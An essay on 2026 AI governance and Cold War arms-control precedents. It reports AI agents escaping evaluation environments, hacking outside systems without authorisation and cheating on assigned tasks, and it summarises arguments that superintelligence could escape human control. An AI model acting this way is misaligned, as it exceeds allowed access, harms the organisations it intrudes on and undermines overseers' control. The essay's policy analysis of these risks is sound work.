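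They do not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes, but they write about economic coercion, "non-market" practices and unauthorised transfers of technology. The Financial Times described the purpose as protection against Chinese interference, and Chinese commentators read it the same way. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation.

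The agreement is about as loose as the safety declarations. Bureaucracy Times notes that the signatories have left open how they will carry it out. The State Department had earlier announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the wider project but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. American officials evidently think a loose agreement has some use, at least when it concerns supply chains.

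Their partners also work on both supply chains and safety. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the Call for Control in September, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in the same month as the San Francisco one. At least five of the ten governments have therefore both joined an American arrangement for staying ahead and asked for more control over frontier models. Protecting a model from theft serves both purposes, since a thief is unlikely to keep its safeguards.

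### Why officials see no contradiction

On the day Trump told the summit that he would not let anyone stifle AI, he also met Xi Jinping. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting says he called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two months earlier, Trump had rejected any international scheme for AI and accepted an incident channel with China in the same week.

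These positions fit together once one asks who could delay an American model under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | Could outsiders delay an American model? | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel with China | Washington and Beijing | No | Agreed |
| White House Accord | The White House and six companies | No | Signed |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten governments led by Washington | No | Signed |
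| Paris Declaration | Governments and companies, convened by France | Hardly | Not signed |
| UN institution with standards and verification | All member states | Possibly | Rejected |

Treasury Secretary Bessent made this distinction himself when he presented the incident channel as nothing like a treaty. Trump's view of diplomacy also allows for such a channel. At the start of his meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, he complained that past leaders had too often avoided talking to countries they disagreed with, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). He was not speaking about AI in particular, but someone with this view can talk to a rival about accidents without accepting the rival's rules.

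The Paris Declaration fits the pattern least well, because the United States would have given up almost nothing by signing it. American officials may fear that voluntary standards written abroad will become binding later. That fear is reasonable, since this has happened to companies that sell in Europe, but it would also be a reason to avoid some of the exchanges on testing that Bessent wants with China.

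Rivalry could still undermine the channel. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists November's tighter American controls on AI chips among the threats to a fragile détente. Officials see no contradiction between the controls and the channel because they expect China to continue treating them separately.

### What the argument for the lead depends on

This argument depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. Protecting American companies' lead also protects other countries if those companies reach a dangerous capability a year early and spend the year making it safe. But if they spend the year moving further ahead, the lead only makes the dangerous system arrive sooner.

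Evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead over China gives an American company little room for caution when its closest competitor is another American company. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. This does not show that Chinese companies would have been more careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic at least disclosed their accidents.

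The best reply to the administration is that staying ahead of China does not protect anyone from an American accident. The escapes that alarmed governments in 2026 came mostly from American laboratories. The White House has partly accepted this point, since the accord's rule against unintended hacking would be unnecessary if staying ahead were enough. The reply supports alerts and outside tests more than a cap on training, because a country that observed a cap alone would still lose its position.

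Several developments should change the minds of people who hold this view. A reliable way to catch cheating, or a record of China keeping a burdensome promise that it could have broken unnoticed, would remove their main reason for expecting rules to favour rivals. A serious accident at a company whose auditors had approved its controls would count against letting companies police themselves.

The American government would also have much more reason to want rules that bind the leading country if it expected to be second. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, also cited in the Financial Times report, think the United States and China are heading for parity and that China could lead in developing large language models by 2030. But clear proof that China had concealed a major incident after promising to report such events would considerably strengthen the administration's case.

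### The case that alerts and tests do too little

Critics on the other side agree that an incident channel would hardly slow anyone down, but see this as its main defect. In September 2026, when leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre replied for the Future of Life Institute that the situation required "practical solutions". He wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets, and the adoption of licensing and liability by every country. To get a licence, companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it, and again before they release it. Companies would be liable in general, and executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm.

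Of the four measures, only the halt is a moratorium. One country could pass all four without a treaty, although it could enforce a halt only on its own territory. Aguirre does not oppose AI as such. He thinks companies can build controllable tools for science and medicine but are not building them now.

Requiring a licence before development is the largest difference from the official texts. The pre-deployment tests in the Call for Control would have missed the agent in the Medicare case, whereas a licensing authority could have asked about that agent before OpenAI trained it. However, no company can guarantee how a model will behave before it exists, so in practice a strict authority would have to refuse permission for frontier training or accept something weaker than a guarantee.

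Aguirre complains that the companies have "already lost control of their products" and cannot regulate themselves. Five days after he published this, six of them promised at the White House to regulate themselves. The summer's accidents support his point that tests can themselves be dangerous, which governments have mostly overlooked. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. More testing of more capable agents will lead to more such incidents unless containment also improves.

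### A draft treaty for a halt

MIRI proposes the treaty that Aguirre's list leaves out. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They envisage a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need official oversight.
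- Owners must register any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Governments ban research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the limits harder to verify.
- People may go on using existing AI applications that are safe.

By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The treaty's ceiling is about a twentieth of that. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of the maximum. The sixteen H100s allowed under the chip limit would therefore manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach the ceiling, so someone who hid a cluster of that size could not do much with it quickly.

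The ban on research is the part of the treaty least like earlier arms control, and the treaty would not last without it. If researchers found ways to cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the treaty's computation ceiling would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, or stop people from publishing and perhaps pursuing certain ideas. Many scientists who would accept the limit on chips would object to such restrictions on research.

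Enforcing such a rule is harsher still. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if diplomacy fails, states must be prepared to destroy a data centre that breaks it. A strike between nuclear powers could itself cause a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that danger because they think the alternative is worse.

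### What the case for a halt needs

Their argument requires several premises, and someone who rejects any one of them has reason to prefer a milder policy.

The most important claim is that a superintelligent system built with anything like present methods would probably escape human control, with results as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its aims, so they cannot know which aims it has acquired. A system much more capable than its developers could then pursue aims they never intended, and the developers would not get a second attempt. The accidents of 2026 show that developers do not fully control today's agents, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were cheating on tasks that people had given them and showed no sign of a larger plan.

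MIRI also assumes that safety research will not catch up while capabilities grow at their present speed, and that tests will not show the last safe point to stop. It sets its ceiling far below the frontier because it thinks nobody can tell which model will be the first dangerous one. If tests could reliably identify that model, governments could agree on a threshold and let training continue up to it, as supporters of a worldwide institution propose.

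Finally, states would have to be able to find large clusters and prefer a world without superintelligence to a chance to build it first. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

The best reply from supporters of limited cooperation is that a halt would not deal with existing models. An agent that can break into a government server could still do so after the treaty took effect, and copies of open-weight models would remain on private computers. Governments would still need to warn each other and learn whether an intrusion was an accident, so an incident channel is useful with or without a halt. MIRI could accept this and still insist that the channel does nothing about the danger that worries it most.

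### Whether small agreements reassure people falsely

A more serious objection is that limited agreements do harm, because people who hear that governments have dealt with AI risk will stop demanding more. In responding to the White House Accord, Sacks treated the companies' promises as an achievement, while Amodei, who had signed the accord, thought most of the work was still to come. A voter who heard only Sacks might reasonably stop worrying.

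How much this matters can be put in a simple inequality. Let c be the amount by which alerts and tests lower the chance of a catastrophe, L the amount by which a halt would lower it, and f the amount by which false reassurance lowers the chance of a halt. Limited cooperation does more good than harm when

c > f × L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that alerts and tests lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Someone who thinks a halt would lower it by 50 points should oppose the alerts and tests if they make a halt more than 2 points less likely. For someone who thinks a halt would lower it by only 5 points, that threshold is 20 points. Two people can therefore agree about how the public will react and still disagree about whether to set up the channel.

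The inequality also shows that the objection is weaker for people who think a halt is unlikely, because reassurance can only reduce whatever chance exists. If the chance of a halt is only 3 percent, even someone with MIRI's view of the danger should oppose alerts only if the alerts would remove more than two-thirds of that chance. The objection is strongest for people who believe both that a halt would prevent a great deal of harm and that it is politically achievable. If small agreements make larger ones more likely, f is negative and the objection disappears.

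The effect could also depend on what governments publish. A working channel carries bad news that would alarm people if they heard it, but governments will probably keep most alerts confidential. The public may then know that the channel exists but not how often officials use it. Publishing a yearly count of serious alerts would reduce this problem without revealing technical details.

A survey could test whether cooperation reassures people and so weakens support for a halt. Researchers could tell half of the respondents about the US-China channel and then ask everyone how strongly they support a halt. If support were about the same in both groups, critics would have less reason to worry, although officials and legislators might react differently from voters.

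Changing MIRI's mind about a halt would take more. The most relevant evidence would be a method that reliably revealed a model's aims, even when the model was more capable than its testers, and that had succeeded on models researchers had secretly given bad aims. A long stall in capabilities would also weaken the case for urgency, but another year without a catastrophe would not, because MIRI expects the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet. The Future of Life Institute's demands are mostly about companies, so a few years in which licensed or audited developers stopped losing control of their agents should matter a lot to it.

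### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much prosperity to risk for safety. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. What did earlier agreements between rivals achieve? American officials expect rivals to cheat, and advocates of a halt fear that modest agreements will take the place of strong ones. Past agreements on weapons and accidents bear on both expectations.
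2. Can governments share safety knowledge without helping a rival? The San Francisco signatories want to protect sensitive knowledge, while the supporters of joint work want some of it to circulate. If the same research makes models both safer and more powerful, they cannot both have what they want.
3. Do joint evaluations produce results that governments can use? The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration rely heavily on testing. MIRI doubts that any test can show when to stop, and the White House has so far preferred to keep its own reviews confidential.
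4. Can anyone check whether others keep their commitments? The case for keeping the lead is strongest if cheating is easy to hide. A treaty like MIRI's is possible only if inspectors can find the chips and establish what their owners are doing with them.

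## What earlier agreements between rivals achieved

Some American officials expect China to cheat on agreements, and some campaigners fear that small agreements crowd out large ones. The history of the Cold War allows a partial test of both views. The United States and the Soviet Union made several narrow agreements about weapons and accidents while preparing for war with each other. Some of these worked for decades, but other arrangements between rivals failed when governments most needed them.

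### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one he meant. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes how the two governments then quickly set up a direct line. The United States proposed it on 12 December, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and it was working by 30 August 1963. The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested such a line in 1958, but negotiations had stalled until the crisis.

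The hotline agreement required little of either government beyond keeping its own end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Officials chose teletype over a telephone because they worried about mistranslation and emotional outbursts. The United States also argued in its proposal that there was no need to list in advance the situations that would justify a message.

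The hotline therefore began without the kind of threshold that critics say the US-China AI incident channel lacks. It could work without one because a head of government, rather than duty officers, decided each time whether to send a message. In 1971 the two governments specified some events that they would report over the line, such as missile launches that the other side might misread.

American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 19 messages between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in six days. The best exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained that American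 aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet forces would not mistake their purpose. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to Syria. The danger passed within hours, partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted. The speed of the line also caused a problem. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out informally how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time he had lunch with his American contact.

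The hotline had also gone unused in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good. Later leaders used it to apply pressure as well as to reassure. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft a message in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and President Carter said he used the line for his toughest message, about the invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on what leaders send through it. The State Department's verdict that the hotline "proved its worth" is fair for the Liberty exchange but somewhat overstates its value in the ultimatum two days later.

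### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States asked for nothing in return, so there was no agreement for either side to violate.

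It is hard to know how much this achieved, because the Soviet Union already kept tight control of its weapons and might have developed similar locks anyway. The approach also became harder to repeat as engineers built later locks deep into the weapons. After 2001, American officials considered giving such locks to Pakistan but decided against it, partly because the locks might have revealed too much about weapon design. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

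### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments told their captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. They also agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where it could send them.

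In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's annual meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting existed to address such complaints. The Americans attended but declined the usual lavish entertainment, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

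The meetings seem to have changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them. In response to Soviet complaints, American pilots had changed the way they approached Soviet bombers. Secrecy probably helped. The U.S. Naval Institute cites a diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him, which the admiral would have found much harder to do in public.

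The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces since 1972, or about seven a year up to 2016, according to Bogart's review of the same name. Without a comparable count for earlier years, this figure cannot show how many incidents the agreement prevented. The agreement covered the high seas, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The U.S. and Russian navies still held their annual meeting in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

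### Accidents and outbreaks

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days. By then detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, requires a government to immediately warn any country that a release might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then send updates. Every member names a contact point, and the agency keeps one open at all hours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report.

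Reporting an accident under the convention is embarrassing for a government, but Chernobyl had shown that governments could not expect to hide a large release. Smaller releases are easier to deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also argue that it had no duty to report.

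Governments have had less success with disease. They rewrote the International Health Regulations after China was slow to report the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Countries must now assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24. The US-China AI channel still lacks such deadlines. Even with these rules, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for details on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by then, but the first sequence did not become public until 11 January.

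Local officials in Wuhan had reasons to play down bad news, but even an open government can suffer for reporting an outbreak. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary travel bans, but the WHO cannot stop governments from imposing them. The risk of a ban gives health ministries a reason to delay reporting while they wait for more test results.

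### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame much of this on a measurement error. Scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The formula therefore overestimates explosions where the rock is colder. American scientists had seen this in 1965, when it gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. In judging Soviet tests, the US government corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested.

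Officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. Seismic estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 percent would fall between half and twice the true size. A 300-kiloton test therefore had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, but Pentagon witnesses told Congress that this uncertainty meant a test measured at 150 kilotons might be 300.

Combining methods makes cheating harder. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. With these factors, a 200-kiloton test would appear legal about one time in five with one method and one time in thirteen with three. A government that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly produce some suspicious readings. However, one high reading proves very little, because a legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would measure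 above the limit half the time.

In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and helped plan a way to settle their countries' dispute over verifying nuclear tests. Each side would measure an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing showed how strong the explosion was. Moscow had by then dropped its objection that the method would let Americans spy on its nuclear secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

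The two governments carried out the experiment in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September. In Nevada, the American cables reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the 1974 treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. After the second test, President Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty came into force in December 1990.

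The experiment also brought together scientists who had spent their careers on opposite sides. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Russian veterans who credit the experiment with later contacts between thousands of specialists. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither officially marked the 30th in 2018.

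### Open skies and secret laboratories

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. Governments signed an Open Skies Treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War, and began flights under it in 2002. By then Washington and Moscow had good satellites, so the flights showed them little new. Smaller members gained more, since they could request copies of the pictures.

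Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights. Military crews from the observing and observed countries flew together, which gave officers regular contact even when their governments were barely speaking. But Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The United States cited these restrictions when it left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021, despite about two decades of regular flights.

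The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons. It bans these weapons but does not provide for inspections, and a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

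The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for the American fear that rivals will cheat. The treaty asked Soviet leaders to give up weapons they thought valuable and could hide in buildings that looked like vaccine factories. Captains had little reason to break the incidents at sea agreement, since they gained little from a dangerous manoeuvre and the other crew saw it immediately.

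### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. In 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, and officials from the two militaries did not speak for about 24 hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to talk to his American counterpart.

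The lines themselves worked. According to Fortune (2023), David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, said that Chinese officials answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings but were reluctant to use it for anything important. The Standard describes the agreement as a procedure for requesting a call, in which the other side has 48 hours or more to reply.

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2023) gives three explanations for China's reluctance to use crisis hotlines. Chinese officials have little freedom to speak without approval from above. Chinese leaders dislike American military operations near their coast and may feel that discussing safety there means accepting them. Chinese military writers also treat a crisis as something to exploit, so answering early could look like giving in. China has also suspended military contacts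 in protest, so a hotline is least reliable when relations are worst.

### What the successes had in common

Four conditions recur in the successful cases: both sides faced the same danger, they kept the subject narrow, they lost little by disclosing information, and named professionals used the arrangement routinely. The failures met some of these conditions too, so they are useful for comparison.

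| Arrangement | Both sides exposed | Narrow subject | Cheap to disclose | Routine professional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Yes | Yes, because leaders choose what to send | Operators only |
| Nuclear locks | Yes | Yes | Yes, for early designs | No |
| Incidents at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Yes | Only when others would find out anyway | Yes |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Partly | Yes | Yes, once Moscow stopped fearing espionage | Yes, for a time |
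| Open Skies | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of satellites | Yes, until the United States left |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disease outbreaks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US-China military lines | Yes | Yes | No, in Beijing's view | Test calls and greetings |

The best guide to which cases succeeded is how much a country stood to lose by disclosing information. Shared danger was present to some extent in every case, so it does not separate the successes from the failures, and a narrow subject is only a slightly better guide. The loss from disclosure depends partly on what happens to the country that discloses first, as South Africa found, and partly on whether the other side would learn the truth anyway. For the AI incident channel, this suggests that the two governments should worry at least as much about how they will treat a country that sends an alert as about how to define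 an incident.

Routine use of a line matters most when the people on it can make decisions. Sedney's Chinese counterparts answered the phone but could not discuss a crisis. By contrast, American and Russian air controllers in Syria, who could move an aircraft without asking a president, used a line as often as ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart, according to press reports that Miller cites.

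These cases are a biased sample. When two governments discuss an arrangement and drop it, often only a memo survives, and historians rarely write books about it. Nobody knows how many narrow proposals between rivals failed even though they required little of either side. If hundreds did, the four conditions would be much less reassuring than they look in the table. Governments may also agree mainly to things they were going to do anyway, which would make the agreements look more effective than they were.

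Secrecy also distorts the record of the successes. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes in which leaders used the hotline during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access to the messages from only one. Many accounts of the other agreements come from people who worked on them or from institutions close to them, and these accounts tend to be favorable.

### Whether small agreements led to larger ones

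When negotiators signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that wider measures would follow. Forty-six days later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline probably did little to bring about the treaty, since talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and fear after the Cuban missile crisis better explains both agreements.

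Members of the 1963 test ban promised to keep working toward a complete ban, but they took 33 years to write one. A 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 banned them entirely. The United States never ratified the 1996 treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) notes, and the treaty has not come into force.

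The 1963 partial test ban took away much of the pressure for a complete ban. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public in the 1950s, but once tests moved underground, most people stopped noticing them. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests that governments have carried out came after the treaty. Advocates of a halt to AI development fear a similar outcome, in which a limited agreement removes the visible part of the problem and lets the rest continue.

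The 150-kiloton limit is an even better example for them. President Carter set the 1974 treaty aside because he feared that opponents in the Senate would use it to block a complete ban. The Reagan administration, which did not want a complete ban, insisted on fixing the 1974 treaty first. CORRTEX suited the administration because it requires a hole near an explosion announced in advance, so it cannot find secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as a virtue, because the more time negotiators spent on such methods, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine, who quote him at length, favoured a complete ban, and Paine worked for an environmental group that was campaigning for one. Gaffney opposed one but described the tactic in the same way.

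Yet the smaller agreement also helped the larger one, a complete ban on testing. The 1988 experiment showed that each country could bring instruments and staff onto the other's test site. By the early 1990s American and Russian scientists were running seismic stations across the former Soviet Union, which made it harder to argue that nobody could verify a complete ban. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on nuclear tests and set a date for ending them altogether.

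Elsewhere, small agreements mostly led to more small agreements. Many pairs of governments copied the hotline, and the United States set up lines with Russia in 2013 and China in 2016 for cyber problems. Other navies copied the incidents at sea agreement. Historians have identified nothing larger that came from sharing the nuclear locks. The record therefore gives little support to the hope that alerts will grow into limits on AI by themselves. It gives somewhat more support to the fear that officials who oppose limits could deliberately use a small agreement to delay them.

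### Where AI is different

In most of these cases, governments owned the warships, bombs and test sites, so they could order people to comply. Most frontier models, however, are built by private companies. A company that reports an accident may lose customers or investors, even when the two governments are on good terms. Reactor operators and hospitals are better comparisons for AI companies than navies are, and the agreements that depend on them have a worse record.

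Private organisations can also help. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site, while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about measurement. The United States had offered the Soviet Union a seismic station in 1979, but withdrew the offer because its new technology export controls covered the equipment. American and Chinese officials could run into the same problem if tools for checking AI commitments depend on restricted chips.

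Software also spreads in ways that weapons did not. A lock works on a warhead because the warhead is a single object in a known place, whereas copies of an open-weight model can be in many places, some of them unknown.

AI also changes much faster than ships or warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union could follow the same rules at sea for decades with an annual meeting. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lost value even at the slower pace of weapons development in the 1970s. Before it took effect in 1976, American laboratories tested new warhead designs at two to seven times the limit, and officials in Washington assumed that the Soviet Union had done much the same. By the time the treaty came into force in 1990, more accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important. An AI capability threshold that took effect two years after it was agreed would encourage the same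 rush, and developers might pass it before it applied.

Seismic stations around the world record a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion, and a reactor accident the size of Chernobyl sets off alarms in other countries. AI accidents are more like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which outsiders suspected but could not prove for more than a decade. They can be even harder to notice, since OpenAI itself took 54 days to find the Medicare breach.

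## Whether safety knowledge can be shared without helping a rival

Rivals have cooperated most successfully when neither lost much by disclosing information. In AI, that loss varies greatly with the kind of safety knowledge. American officials can explain how they define an AI incident while teaching China almost nothing about building models. But if they explain how to get the best performance out of a model when testing it for dangerous abilities, Chinese developers can use the same technique to improve their products.

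In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of technical research are safe for rival countries to do together. Some joint research already happens. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated with China more often than with any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Universities check partners against sanctions lists and research topics against export-control lists, but these checks rarely consider how a particular piece of AI research could help a rival, a gap that Bucknall and colleagues wanted to fill.

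### Four risks of working with a rival

They identify four risks:

1. Advancing capability worldwide. Work meant to make models safer can also make them more capable, for everyone.
2. Advancing the rival's capability in particular. A leading country loses ground if its partner gains more from the joint work, whether from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it receives along the way.
3. Exposing sensitive information. To estimate what an AI-aided cyber attack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses, and a foreign partner would learn them too.
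4. Giving openings for harmful acts. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse computers that it received for safety work.

Sharing safety knowledge can shrink the American lead or bring dangerous abilities closer, and it can do one without the other. A discovery that speeds up both the United States and its rival by a month leaves the lead unchanged but brings dangerous abilities closer. Officials who care mainly about the lead could accept that, but people who want slower development could not. A discovery that helps only the country that is behind shrinks the lead without advancing the frontier.

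### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Capability worldwide | Rival's capability | Sensitive information | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
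| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate. Each area does at least as well in every column as the one below it, so governments that accept the ratings should prefer the same areas whichever risk they fear most, such as leaks or the loss of their lead.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for what a company's safety framework should contain. Agreeing on them carries little risk because negotiators mostly write down what both sides already know, and can leave out anything touching on national security. Countries can even agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft, because they can specify what good protection requires without describing their own defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standards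 bodies to favour their own industries, although Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of these bodies uncommon.

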